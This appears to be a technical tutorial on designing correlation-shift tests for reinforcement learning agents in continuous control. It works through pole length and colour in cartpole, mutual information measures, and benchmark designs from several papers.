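# Testing reinforcement learning agents under correlation shift in continuous control tasks

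## What a correlation shift is and why it can break a control agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. In doing so, it picks up regularities in the training environment, including some that do not hold elsewhere. If nearly every long pole that an agent has to balance is blue, the agent can judge a pole's length almost as well from its colour as from the length itself. A correlation shift is a change between training and test that breaks such a pairing. Each length and each colour appears as often as before, but in different combinations. An agent that relies on colour will then mishandle many poles, even though it has seen all the lengths and colours before.

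### The control problem

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ of each next state, a reward function $R(s_t,a_t)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$.

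In continuous control, actions are vectors of real numbers, such as the torques that a robot's motors apply at its joints. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of simulated tasks of this kind. In the cartpole tasks, a cart slides along a rail with a pole hinged to it, and the agent pushes the cart to swing the pole up or keep it upright. The state is described by four numbers and the action by one, the push. The suite's simplified humanoid needs 54 numbers for the state and 21 for the action. In all but one of the task families, each component of an action lies between −1 and 1, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, cannot exceed 1,000. The suite remains a standard benchmark, and *V-Simba* (2026) describes the suite's tasks as ranging from 3 state dimensions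 and 1 action dimension to 223 state dimensions and 38 action dimensions.

An agent that learns from images receives an observation $o_t$, the pixels, rather than the state. A network called the encoder turns the observation into a much shorter vector $z_t$, the representation, and the policy uses this to choose the action. In the experiments in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023), the encoder reduces an image of 84 by 84 pixels in three colour channels, about 21,000 numbers, to a vector of 56. Those 56 numbers hold all the information the policy gets about the pole in that frame. The encoder learns largely from the reward, so training favours anything in the image that helps to predict which actions lead to reward.

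### The definition

Let $u$ and $v$ be two features of the environment, such as the length of the pole and its colour. A correlation shift occurs when

$$p_{\text{train}}(u,v)\neq p_{\text{test}}(u,v),\qquad p_{\text{train}}(u)=p_{\text{test}}(u),\qquad p_{\text{train}}(v)=p_{\text{test}}(v).$$

The joint distribution, which gives the frequency of each combination, changes. The two marginal distributions, which give the frequency of each length and of each colour taken alone, stay as they were. A made-up case with two lengths and two colours:

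| Combination | Probability in training | Probability at test |
|---|---|---|
| long, blue | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| long, green | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| short, blue | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| short, green | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In both columns, half the poles are long and half are blue, so counting lengths and colours separately would show no difference between training and test.

The classification literature defines correlation shift somewhat more loosely. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) defines it as any difference between two datasets in the correlation between label and sensitive attribute. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) requires that the label's marginal stay fixed and that inputs with a given label and spurious attribute have the same distribution in both datasets, but it lets the attribute's frequency change. Its example is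 a set of photographs in which most men have dark hair, so a model trained on them may misjudge a man with blond hair. For a control test, it is worth fixing both marginals, because if the test also had more blue poles overall, a fall in return might come from the extra blue poles rather than from the changed pairing. Yi and colleagues' second condition also applies, so a long green pole should look and move in the test exactly as it did in training.

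The definition fits best when the features stay constant throughout an episode. In *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call these fixed settings the episode's context. They specify a generalisation problem by choosing one set of contexts for training and another for testing, with equal weight on each context in a set by default. A correlation shift can keep the same set of contexts and change only the weights. Features that the agent changes during an episode, such as its own position, are harder to treat this way because their frequencies depend on the policy as well as the test design.

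### How the pairing misleads a cartpole agent

Dunion and colleagues built a cartpole task in which the pole comes in two lengths and its colour usually indicates its length during training. A longer pole responds differently to the same push, so the agent needs a different policy for each length and has to identify the pole from the image. It can use the length itself or infer the length from the colour, which has no effect on the physics.

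Because length and colour predict each other, the encoder may put both into the same component of the representation. That component takes one value for "long and blue" and another for "short and green", and the policy learns a good response to each. If the agent is then given a long green pole, the change in colour shifts the shared component, so the policy receives something close to the vector for a short pole and pushes as if the pole were short. The agent may therefore fail even if it has learned how to swing up a long pole. A similar failure could occur with an encoder that represents length and colour separately if the policy relies on colour, and returns alone do not distinguish the two cases.

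Some arithmetic shows why such a fault can stay hidden until the test. Write $R(u,v)$ for the agent's average return on one combination. Then

$$\bar R_{\text{train}}=\sum_{u,v}p_{\text{train}}(u,v)\,R(u,v),\qquad \bar R_{\text{test}}=\sum_{u,v}p_{\text{test}}(u,v)\,R(u,v).$$

Suppose an agent earns 850 on each common combination in the table above and 200 on each rare one. It averages 720 in training and 330 after the reversal. Its return on each combination is unchanged, but the test gives more weight to the combinations it handles badly. The low return on rare combinations may come from reliance on colour, but it could also come from lack of practice with them, and a test needs control runs to tell these causes apart.

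### Why a new-colour test is a different test

Most earlier tests of visual generalisation in control showed the agent visuals it had never seen. Grigsby and Qi (2020), in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, rebuilt Control Suite tasks with random floor textures, landscape photographs as backgrounds, new body colours, and shifted cameras and lights, but left the dynamics unchanged. They trained agents on the original graphics and tested them on 100 new appearances. One agent used image augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. Its return still fell from 919 to 28 on a walking task and from 987 to 219 on cartpole balancing. Kirk and colleagues describe a similar benchmark, the Distracting Control Suite, which varies features such as object colours and camera angles.

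In these tests the marginal distributions change, because colours and backgrounds that had probability zero in training become common. Several established types of shift also change marginal distributions. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) describes covariate shift, label shift and demographic shift as changes in the marginal distribution of the inputs, the labels and a sensitive attribute, respectively. Some tests change both marginal distributions and correlations. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a control task in which eight of twelve input features correlate with the best action during training but become pure noise at test time. This removes the correlation, but it may also change how often each feature value occurs.

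Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, gave formulas that keep the two apart. They call the arrival of unseen feature values diversity shift. With $p$ and $q$ for the training and test distributions, $y$ for the label and $z$ for the features that do not determine it, they define

$$D_{\text{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz,$$

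where $\mathcal S$ holds the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two distributions and $\mathcal T$ those that occur in both. Both quantities run from 0 to 1. If length plays the part of the label and colour that of $z$, the reversal in the table scores 0 for diversity shift and 0.6 for correlation shift. Repainting every pole in colours absent from training would score 1 and 0.

An agent can pass either test and fail the other. For example, an agent that relies on colour when the pole is blue or green, and on length otherwise, handles a purple pole but mishandles a long green one. Another agent may have learned to separate length from colour within the range of images it trained on, so that it handles any reshuffling of blue and green, but still produce a useless representation when the background becomes a mountain lake. If the body has a single colour throughout training, colour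 carries no information about the best action, so a test with new colours cannot show what the agent would have done had colour been informative.

Ye and colleagues found some evidence for this independence in image classification. They compared fifteen algorithms designed for distribution shift with ordinary training on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. No algorithm consistently beat ordinary training on both groups. Three did better than ordinary training under diversity shift and worse under correlation shift, and two did the opposite. The margins were often small, and those two owed their lead under correlation shift to a single artificial dataset of coloured digits. Because the result comes from classifiers, it gives a reason to run both tests on control agents but supports little beyond that.

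### An early statement of the problem

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early formal account of agents that latch on to the wrong part of an observation. They fixed one underlying MDP and varied only the function that turns its state into an observation:

$$\phi_\theta(s)=h\big(f(s),\,g_\theta(s)\big).$$

Here $f$ produces the features that stay the same in every level, $g_\theta$ produces features that differ from level to level and do not matter to the task, and $h$ combines the two. The agent trains on a finite sample of $\theta$ values. The generalisation gap is its average return on that sample minus its expected return over the whole distribution. Since the dynamics never change, any gap must come from the way the agent uses its observations.

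Song and colleagues' motivating example was the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where reward grows with distance travelled to the right. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent highlighted the timer and scoreboard, which advance as the agent does. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average return on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation between runs of about 40. They noted that earlier benchmarks with changing backgrounds had tied the background to the agent's progress loosely or not at all, whereas their own construction made the link explicit.

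This is close to a correlation shift, but not quite one. Each new level has a new $g_\theta$, which can change both how the irrelevant features look and how they relate to the state, so we cannot tell from the gap which change caused it. The cartpole task also differs in that pole length changes the dynamics from one episode to the next, and the irrelevant colour is correlated with pole length.

### Where spurious correlations come from

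A correlation can come from a hidden common cause. Suppose two workshops supply the poles in equal numbers. The first paints its poles blue and makes four long ones for every short one; the second paints its poles green and makes four short ones for every long one. Their combined output has the training probabilities in the table above, although neither colour nor length affects the other. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes the same structure in agents trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. In its training data, factual questions carry a particular text cue and usually call for a web search, while mathematics questions call for a Python interpreter. The type of question determines both the cue and the right tool. The agent calls the search tool when a mathematics question carries the cue.

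Too little data can also produce a correlation, even without a common cause. If a coin toss decides the colour of each of two long and two short poles, colour will separate the lengths perfectly one time in eight. With ten poles of each length, the chance is about one in half a million. Dunion and colleagues cite both lack of data and limited coverage of the possible feature values as causes of correlation, and give the example of a driving agent whose training environment has many aggressive drivers in green cars.

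The third source is specific to learning by interaction, because the agent's own actions determine what data it collects. Dunion and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to reach a goal. At first it wanders, and its position is only weakly correlated with the goal's. As it improves, it spends more time near the goal, so the two positions become strongly correlated in the data it collects. Nobody designed this correlation, which can strengthen as the agent improves, and inspecting the environment before training would not reveal it.

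### Mutual information and conditional mutual information

Two quantities from information theory describe how far such links go. The mutual information between $U$ and $V$ compares the joint distribution with what it would be if the two were independent:

$$I(U;V)=\sum_{u,v}p(u,v)\log_2\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}.$$

Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent. For the training column of the table it is about 0.28 bits, and it would be 1 bit if length could always be predicted from colour. The test column also gives 0.28 bits. Mutual information measures how well colour predicts length but does not depend on which colour goes with which length, so it cannot detect a reversal by itself.

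Conditional mutual information (CMI) measures what one variable still tells about another once a third is known:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=\sum_{x,y,z}p(x,y,z)\log_2\frac{p(x,y\mid z)}{p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)}.$$

For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums. In the workshop example, the CMI of colour and length given the workshop is zero, because someone who knows which workshop a pole came from learns nothing more about its length from its colour. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example. Countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates per head, but wealth largely explains the link, so the CMI given wealth is smaller than the plain mutual information. CMI can also be larger than the plain mutual information. For example, two independent flips of a fair coin have zero mutual information, but if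 you know whether they match, either result determines the other.

The distinction matters for disentangled representations, in which separate parts carry separate features. A common way to obtain one is to push the mutual information between the parts towards zero. But if length and colour correlate in training, parts that record them correctly must correlate too, so requiring zero mutual information rules out the correct answer. Funke and colleagues worked through a small linear example in which two quantities with a correlation of 0.8 had to be recovered from noisy measurements of each. The best ordinary predictor estimated each quantity as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other's, because the second measurement helps to cancel the noise in the first. It explained 91.9% of the variance in training and 87.6% once the correlation was removed. Requiring zero mutual information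 between the parts lowered these figures to 69.8% and 65.0%. When the requirement was instead zero conditional mutual information (CMI) given the true quantities, the predictor used only each quantity's own measurement and explained 90.9% in both conditions, one percentage point less than the best ordinary predictor in training.

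## Choosing which features to correlate

A correlation-shift test needs a feature that the agent should use, such as pole length, and a second feature that it could use instead during training, such as pole colour. Whether a pair gives an informative test depends on four conditions, all of which the designer can check before starting long training runs.

### Step 1: Pick a feature that changes the best policy

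The relevant feature must affect which action is best. Otherwise, an agent that mistakes a long pole for a short one loses no reward, and every agent passes the test. Dunion and colleagues vary the shape of the controlled body, which changes the dynamics, and infer that each shape needs its own optimal policy. That is probably right for their tasks, but different dynamics do not always require a very different policy. A controller that measures the pole's angle and corrects it can often balance a somewhat longer pole with the same corrections.

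The designer can measure how much is at stake. Write $R_u(\pi)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ when the relevant feature has the value $u$, and let $\pi$ range over policies that observe neither feature of the pair. Then

$$\Delta=\sum_u p(u)\,\max_{\pi}R_u(\pi)\;-\;\max_{\pi}\sum_u p(u)\,R_u(\pi)$$

is the gain from knowing $u$. The first term is the average return of specialists, each trained on a single value of $u$, and the second is the return of the best compromise policy. As a made-up example, suppose a specialist earns 850 on its own pole length and 300 on the other, while the best compromise earns 600 on both. Then $\Delta$ is 250, and an agent that misjudges the length loses 550. If the compromise earned 840, training would put little pressure on the agent to identify the pole by any means, and a good score at test would show only that the task was easy.

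### Step 2: Check that the observation shows it

An agent that cannot see the relevant feature has to use the spurious one. In the training table of the previous section, colour matches length in 80% of episodes. With the made-up returns above, an agent that follows colour averages 740 in training, compared with 600 for the compromise, so following colour is the best it can do. After the reversal, it averages 410. This drop is caused by the missing information rather than a failure of learning, so a better encoder would not help.

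Pole mass would be a poor choice because the agent may not be able to infer it from what it observes. One of the cartpole variants in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* has a pole three times as heavy as the standard one but the same length. The two could look the same in a picture, so the agent would have to push the cart and watch how the pole responds. The agents in the experiments of Dunion and colleagues receive three consecutive frames, which is enough to estimate speed but may be too little to estimate mass. Pole length, by contrast, is visible in every frame.

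One way to check whether length can be determined from the images is to collect images in which a coin toss decides the colour, then train a classifier to predict the length. The images should have the same resolution as the agent's observations, because a small change in a joint's position may not be visible at 84 by 84 pixels. They should also cover the poses that occur during an episode, since a walking body's legs can hide each other.

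### Step 3: Pair it with a feature that is easier to read

The spurious feature should be easier to extract than the relevant one. Otherwise the agent may learn the relevant feature first and pass the test without having had a reason to use the spurious one. This would probably happen if pole length were paired with a faint texture on the cart.

The kind of encoder that Dunion and colleagues use can detect colour easily. It has four convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters, and the first layer has a stride of two, so each unit in the last layer receives input from a patch of 15 by 15 pixels. One patch on the pole is enough to tell blue from green. Length depends on where the pole ends relative to the cart, so the encoder will usually have to combine several patches. For other pairs of features, a designer can compare difficulty by counting how many labelled images a small network needs to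 recognise each feature reliably.

The easy feature should not make the relevant one harder to see. If the floor is green, the length of a green pole may be harder to measure than that of a blue one, so a lower return on long green poles could come from poor contrast. Colours also differ in brightness, so converting the images to greyscale does not reliably remove the pairing. Dunion and colleagues repeated their cartpole experiment with greyscale images and report that the results still held, presumably because blue and green come out as different shades of grey.

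### Step 4: Confirm that the simulator can set each feature alone

The test must include every combination of the two features, even those that are rare in training, and changing one feature must leave everything else the same. A common problem is that a third property changes with one of the two. If a simulator computes mass from volume, a longer pole is also heavier. This does no harm if it happens equally in both colours, but the designer should then describe the relevant feature as length and mass together. The long-pole variant in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem by doubling the length from 0.5 to 1.0 and keeping the mass at 0.1.

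A short script can test whether the features are independent by starting all four combinations from the same state and applying the same recorded sequence of pushes. The long blue and long green poles should follow identical trajectories, and their rendered frames should differ only in the colour of the pole. Long and short poles should follow different trajectories. Without this check, a fall in return at test could come from an unintended difference in physics.

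Two features are unsuitable for a correlation shift test if one causes the other. Wet roads lengthen braking distances, so a simulator that paired wet roads with short braking distances would be changing the physics, and an agent would be right to rely on the usual link.

### The Control Suite design

Dunion and colleagues apply one scheme to four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The agent swings up a pole on a cart, makes a two-legged body walk, uses a finger to spin an object on a hinge, or makes a one-legged hopper stand. In each task the controlled body comes in two versions, A and B, which differ slightly in morphological properties such as lengths and joint positions. In cartpole, the differences include the length of the pole. The paper's code gives the exact model of each body.

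At the start of each episode, the environment picks body A or B with equal probability and then picks its colour, and both stay fixed until the episode ends. In training, A is usually blue and B is usually green. The agent sees only images and receives no label for its body.

The colour is on the controlled body, so the same pixels carry both features. This makes the design harder than one with an informative background, where an encoder can succeed by ignoring part of the picture. It also suits testing disentanglement, because the encoder has to separate two properties of one object. A limitation is that each task has only two bodies. The agent has to tell them apart but need not represent length as a quantity, so success does not show that it could handle a pole of intermediate length.

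### Distraction and composition

In the Control Suite tasks, one feature of the pair is irrelevant. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) built eight tasks that also include pairs in which both features are relevant. Four use Carla, a driving simulator, and four use Robosuite, a simulator for robot arms. Ding and colleagues call a correlation between a relevant and an irrelevant feature a distraction correlation, and one between two relevant features a composition correlation. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for features $u$ and $v$, then $\pi^*(u,v)$ depends only on $u$ under a distraction correlation and on both features under a composition correlation.

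Four of the tasks involve distraction:

- In Lift, the arm picks up a cube that is green on the left of the table and red on the right. The test swaps the colours.
- In Wipe, the arm cleans a dirty region. When the region runs along one diagonal, a cube lies to the arm's right, and when it runs along the other, the cube lies to the left. The test swaps the sides.
- In Brightness, many vehicles surround the agent's car by day and none do in the evening. The test has heavy traffic in the evening and empty roads by day.
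- In CarType, trucks drive slowly and motorcycles fast, and the test reverses this.

The other four involve composition:

- In Stack, a red cube and a green plate are on the same side of the table in training and on opposite sides at test.
- In Door, a door close to the arm has a low handle and a distant door has a high one. The test reverses the heights.
- In Crossing, a pedestrian crosses only when the traffic light is green. At test the pedestrian crosses on red.
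- In Behavior, another driver is aggressive. That driver overtakes on the left when the agent's car is in front and speeds up when the agent's car is behind. At test the driver always slows down to block the agent.

The two kinds of correlation test different abilities. Under distraction, the agent has already learned the right response to a rare combination. A red cube on the left needs the same grasp as a green cube on the left, so the agent only has to ignore colour. In Stack, the agent must use the positions of both the cube and the plate. It has to carry the cube across the table, a movement that training never required because the cube and plate were always on the same side. It may fail because it assumed the plate would be near the cube, or because it saw the plate correctly but had never practised the longer movement.

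In one experiment, Ding and colleagues penalised large weights in the first layer of an agent's policy and value networks, which pushes the agent to use fewer of its inputs. The penalty made the agent more robust under distraction but did not help under composition. This supports the distinction, since one would expect this result if distraction mainly requires the agent to ignore an input, but the evidence is limited to one penalty and one learning algorithm.

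Distraction is the better choice for a first test because a low return on rare combinations has fewer possible explanations. Composition is worth adding when the agent will have to recombine skills after deployment, but the designer should then confirm that every combination is feasible. For example, the arm has to be able to reach a high handle on a nearby door.

Some of these tasks also need adjusting before they fit the strict definition of a correlation shift. Ding and colleagues describe the pairings as absolute, so the test combinations never occur in training. When each feature has two values, swapping an absolute pairing keeps each value's frequency the same only if both values are equally common. The behavior task departs further from the definition, because a driver who always slows down is new to the agent. It also fits the second step above poorly, since the agent cannot know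 another driver's temperament until the car moves. The brightness task fits better, but only because the agent receives a list of numbers. In camera images, darkness would hide the traffic as well as indicate how much of it there was.

### Designs that change more than the pairing

*BECAUSE* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reuses the Lift task for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from recorded episodes and does not act until training is over. In the recordings, the cube's colour is correlated with its position, and this correlation changes at test time. There are three data sets of 1,000 episodes each, one recorded with a random policy, one with a moderately good policy and one with an expert policy.

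Recording adds a second source of correlation. Lin and colleagues distinguish a hidden cause in the environment, which links parts of the state, from one in the recording policy, which links states to actions. If the recording policy handled green cubes differently from red ones, the data would connect colour with action even where position did not. An online agent could test that connection by trying other actions, but an offline agent cannot. The safest recording policy therefore has no access to colour. The stated goal could also make colour relevant. Lin and colleagues describe the task as lifting an object with a specific colour configuration, and the agent might need colour to identify that object. Their other two shifted environments change the number of doors to open and the number of pedestrians, so they alter how often individual feature values occur.

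The December 2025 survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* creates the task mentioned earlier with a wrapper, which is code that modifies an existing environment. The wrapper adds eight inputs to cartpole's usual four numbers. During training, the added inputs encode the best action in a way that differs between four training domains, and at test they turn to noise. The survey applies the wrapper to the standard pole, the longer pole and the heavier pole.

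This shift differs from the one in coloured cartpole. There, colour is a clue to the pole's length, and an agent that relies on it still has to use the pole's angle and speed to decide how to push. The wrapper's extra numbers indicate the push itself, so an agent could do well in training without using the pole's state at all. At test, it could fail either because its shortcut had stopped working or because it had never received such inputs. Shuffling the extra numbers among time steps would be closer to a correlation shift, because it keeps their overall distribution but breaks their link to the action. The base environment, CartPole-v1, also has only two actions, left and right, so it is not a continuous control task.

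### Images or state vectors

The same pair of features can make a good test with images and a bad one with state vectors. The Control Suite's state for cartpole describes the position and motion of the cart and pole but leaves out the pole's length. If a designer appended only a number for colour, colour would be the only direct sign of length, and the test would fail the second condition. Appending the length as well would fix this, but the network would then receive both features as single numbers, and neither would be easier to read. Adding noise to the length could make it harder to read than colour.

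Training on state vectors is usually faster than training on images, and the designer can remove the spurious feature exactly. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, the proposed agent cannot use the shortcut because it receives only cartpole's four original numbers, while the comparison agent receives all twelve. Separate components also make some remedies possible. Ding and colleagues' algorithm replaces one component of a state with the value from another sample that differs strongly in that component and little in the rest. They note that this sometimes breaks real causal links between components as well as spurious ones. No single pixel corresponds to a feature as a component of a state vector does, and they tested the algorithm only on low-dimensional states.

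A vector test doesn't measure whether the agent can separate the features. It supplies colour and position as different numbers, so a failure comes from how the network uses them. With images, the encoder may also have merged the two features before the policy receives them. Lin and colleagues ran an image version of the door-opening task but not of the one with coloured cubes, so the Control Suite design is the only one of the four that tests a colour correlation from pixels.

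### Features that last and features that change

Body shape and colour stay fixed throughout each episode in the Control Suite tasks, so each episode's return comes from a single combination of shape and colour.

In Lift, the cube starts on the left or the right, but it moves once the arm picks it up while its colour stays the same. The designer sets the correlation at the start, and the agent's behaviour affects it from then on. In Behavior, the agent's own driving helps to determine whether its car is in front. The mathematical model that Ding and colleagues propose allows for such changes at every step. Each component $i$ of the next state follows

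$$s^i_{t+1}\sim P^i_t(\,\cdot\mid s_t,a_t,c_t),\qquad c_t\sim P^c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is a hidden cause that can affect several components at once. A shift then means a change in the distribution $P^c_t$ of the hidden cause. This describes a world in which human activity affects both light and traffic from moment to moment, but it does not keep the frequency of each feature value constant, so the designer has to check that separately.

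The simplest way to use a moving object is to define the correlation over its starting positions and to state this in the report. A feature that must change over time, such as a background video, needs more care because its correlations can span many time steps. Dunion and colleagues leave background videos and camera angles to future work. They note that their method conditions only on the previous time step and may need a longer history to handle these features.

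| Source | Task | Correlated pair | Kind | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunion and colleagues | Cartpole swing-up | Pole length and colour | Distraction | Images |
| Dunion and colleagues | Walker walk, finger spin, hopper stand | Body shape and colour | Distraction | Images |
| Ding and colleagues | Lift | Cube position and colour | Distraction | Vector of 50 numbers |
| Ding and colleagues | Wipe | Shape of dirty region and cube position | Distraction | Vector of 30 |
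| Ding and colleagues | Brightness | Traffic density and daylight | Distraction | Vector of 24 |
| Ding and colleagues | CarType | Vehicle speed and type | Distraction | Vector of 12 |
| Ding and colleagues | Stack | Cube position and plate position | Composition | Vector of 110 |
| Ding and colleagues | Door | Door distance and handle height | Composition | Vector of 22 |
| Ding and colleagues | Crossing | Traffic light and pedestrian's crossing | Composition | Vector of 12 |
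| Ding and colleagues | Behavior | Relative position and other driver's behaviour | Composition, with new behaviour at test | Vector of 12 |
| Lin and colleagues | Lift, from recorded data | Cube position and colour | Distraction | Vector |
| *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* | CartPole-v1 with wrapper | Best action and eight added numbers | Shortcut to the action, replaced by noise | Vector of 12 |

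## Setting the strength of the correlation and the shift at test

Once a suitable pair of features is available, the designer chooses how often the common combinations should occur in training and how often at test. If each feature has two equally common values, each choice is a single number.

### The joint table

In the training environments of Dunion and colleagues, body A is blue and body B is green, each with probability 0.95. Each body occurs in half the episodes, so halving the colour probabilities gives the training column below.

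| Combination | Training | Reversed test | Uncorrelated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, blue | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| A, green | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| B, blue | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| B, green | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

For a general correlation strength $p$, each common combination has probability $p/2$ in training and each rare one has probability $(1-p)/2$. At test, the combinations that were common in training have total probability $q$. In the reversed test, $q=1-p$, and in the uncorrelated test, $q=1/2$.

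The swap leaves the frequency of each colour unchanged only because both features split evenly. If 70% of episodes used body A, with the same colour probabilities as before, 68% of bodies would be blue in training but only 32% after the swap. If the designer instead kept the body and colour frequencies fixed, at least 38% of episodes would have to show a blue A, and the correlation could go no lower than about −0.45, compared with 0.88 in training. The designer can still create an uncorrelated test with any frequencies by multiplying the two marginal probabilities to get the probability of each combination.

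### Measuring the strength

If we code the two bodies as +1 and −1, and likewise the two colours, both features have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation coefficient is then the average of their product, which is $+1$ with probability $p$ and $-1$ otherwise:

$$\rho=p-(1-p)=2p-1.$$

The mutual information follows just as directly. Colour alone carries one bit of uncertainty, and once the body is known the remaining uncertainty is $H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, so

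$$I=1-H(p).$$

At $p=0.95$ the correlation is 0.90 and the mutual information is about 0.71 bits. At $p=0.99$ they are 0.98 and about 0.92 bits. The correlation changes sign under a reversal, but the mutual information does not.

Researchers measure the strength of the correlation in different ways. Dunion and colleagues report $p$, which they set to 0.95. Funke and colleagues report the correlation coefficient $\rho$, which they varied from 0 to 0.8 when training classifiers on photographs of celebrities in which smiling was correlated with being male. Since $p=(1+\rho)/2$, their strongest setting is equivalent to $p=0.9$, which is weaker than the standard setting in the control tasks.

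### What reliance on colour costs

The invented agent from earlier earns 850 on common combinations and 200 on rare ones. If this is because it chooses its policy by colour, its average return is $850p+200(1-p)$ in training and $850q+200(1-q)$ at test.

| $p$ | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) | Training | Uncorrelated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 720 | 525 | 330 |
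| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 817.5 | 525 | 232.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 843.5 | 525 | 206.5 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 850 | 525 | 200 |

At $p=0.95$ the agent would gain only 32.5 points in training, less than 4%, by learning to tell the bodies apart by shape. After the reversal, failing to do so lowers its return by 617.5 points. Dunion and colleagues report standard errors between 12 and 183 points for their average test returns, so a training loss of 32.5 could easily go unnoticed. The incentive to learn the distinction also shrinks as $p$ rises, to 6.5 points at $p=0.99$.

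A very low $p$ has the opposite problem. If a compromise policy that ignored both features earned 600, following colour would beat it only above $p\approx0.62$. Below that, even an agent that could not see the body's shape would have little reason to use colour.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a general result of this kind in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They consider a proxy goal that usually calls for the same behaviour as the intended one, such as going to the corner of a maze where the cheese nearly always lies instead of looking for the cheese itself. The two goals call for different behaviour on a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a share $\beta$ of levels after deployment. On those levels, a policy that is optimal for the proxy can lose more than $C$, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training finds some policy whose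 average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\leq\varepsilon$, at least one policy meets that standard in training but pursues the proxy after deployment, where its average return is more than $\beta C$ below the best.

In the coloured tasks, $\alpha$ corresponds to $1-p$, and $\beta$ to $p$ when the correlation is reversed. With $p=0.95$ and $C$ just under 0.65, the predicted shortfall is about 0.62, which matches the 617.5 points above. The theorem shows that training may return such a policy, but not how likely this is, because it leaves out the learner's tendency to pick up some rules before others. The theorem's proxy is a goal and colour is a visual cue, but the averaging is the same.

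### Reversed or uncorrelated

Let $g$ be an agent's average return on the common combinations minus its average return on the rare ones. Moving from training to test changes its average return by

$$\bar R_{\text{train}}-\bar R_{\text{test}}=(p-q)\,g.$$

The drop is $(2p-1)g$ under a reversal and half that when the features become uncorrelated, so a reversal is the more sensitive test for a given number of episodes. The uncorrelated test is probably closer to most deployments, since an informative colour is more likely to become meaningless than to take on the opposite meaning.

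The choice matters more if the agent keeps learning after the switch, as the agents of Dunion and colleagues do. In the reversed environment, colour still carries 0.71 bits of information about the body. An agent can recover there by learning the opposite colour rule, and may never learn to read the shape, so its recovery is weak evidence that it has stopped relying on colour. In the uncorrelated environment no colour rule helps, so an agent that returns to a high return on both bodies must be getting its information from something other than colour.

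Running both tests also lets us calculate the average returns on common and rare combinations, because it gives two equations for these two unknowns. Dunion and colleagues' plain agent, SVEA, which trains on altered as well as original images, averaged 233.1 on the reversed cartpole test and 371.5 on the uncorrelated one. These scores imply returns of about 525 on common combinations and 218 on rare ones. The invented agent above was therefore too competent, since SVEA did badly on rare combinations and had not mastered the common ones either. Dunion and colleagues' plots of the returns for each combination support this.

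However, sampling error can make this calculation unreliable. When trained with an added objective that reduces CMI, the same agent averaged 746.0 and 878.8, which would imply a return of 1,026 on common combinations, above the maximum of 1,000. Each average came from ten episodes for each of five training runs, and the first has a standard error of 78, so sampling error can easily explain the impossible value. Measuring the return on each combination directly avoids this problem.

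### How many rare episodes the agent sees

A high $p$ makes colour a better guide and gives the agent less practice with the rare combinations. A budget of one million simulator steps contains 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. At $p=0.95$, about 50 of those episodes have a rare combination, 25 for each of the two. At $p=0.99$, about ten do, five for each.

Those are averages, and at $p=0.99$ the count has a standard deviation of about three, so one training run might include six rare episodes and another fourteen. The designer can remove this variation by shuffling blocks of 200 episodes with fixed contents. Each block would contain 95 episodes of each common combination and five of each rare one for $p=0.95$, or 99 and one for $p=0.99$.

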